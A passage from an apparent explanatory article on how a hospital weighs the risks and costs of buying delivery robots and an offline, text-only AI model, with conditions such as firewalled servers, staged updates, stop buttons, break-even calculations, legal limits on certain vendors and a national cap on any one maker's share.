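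So the hospital buys all three, with conditions. The robots must first complete a full day's work with the internet disconnected. They then run from a local server behind a firewall, and staff try each update on one robot before installing it on the others. Every robot has a stop button that cuts its motors, and porters still carry urgent medicines. The model has no internet connection and can only draft text. The server's management controller is on its own network, and staff install new firmware only after a trial. The total is $205,000, compared with $310,000 with the other robots and the other model.

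A cautious hospital would reverse its choice and buy the other robots if the chosen ones failed the offline trial, because the conditions would then offer little protection and the break-even chance would fall to $100,000 ÷ $1.5 million, or about 7 per cent. It would also do so if the other robots' price fell from $45,000 to $30,000 each, which would lower the break-even chance to 5 per cent. If the IT department later let the model send emails or change patients' records, half of the risk might remain instead of a tenth, and the model's break-even chance would drop from 30 to 6 per cent. The hospital should reconsider the alternatives before it grants those powers.

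The law could also rule out the model. An American veterans' hospital is part of a federal civilian agency, so it could not use a DeepSeek model, no matter how well it isolated the machine.

Meeting the conditions on the cheaper robots costs $5,000 a year, which pays for about two hours of a technician's time each week at $50 an hour. A hospital that cannot spare those hours, or that will cut them in the next budget, cannot keep meeting the conditions, so it should buy the more expensive robots or keep its porters.

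The health ministry also has to plan for the same robots stopping in every hospital on the same day, when there would not be enough porters to hire. It could let each hospital choose its robots but limit any one maker to, say, a third of the country's hospital robots, much as Britain once capped Huawei's share of its 5G masts.
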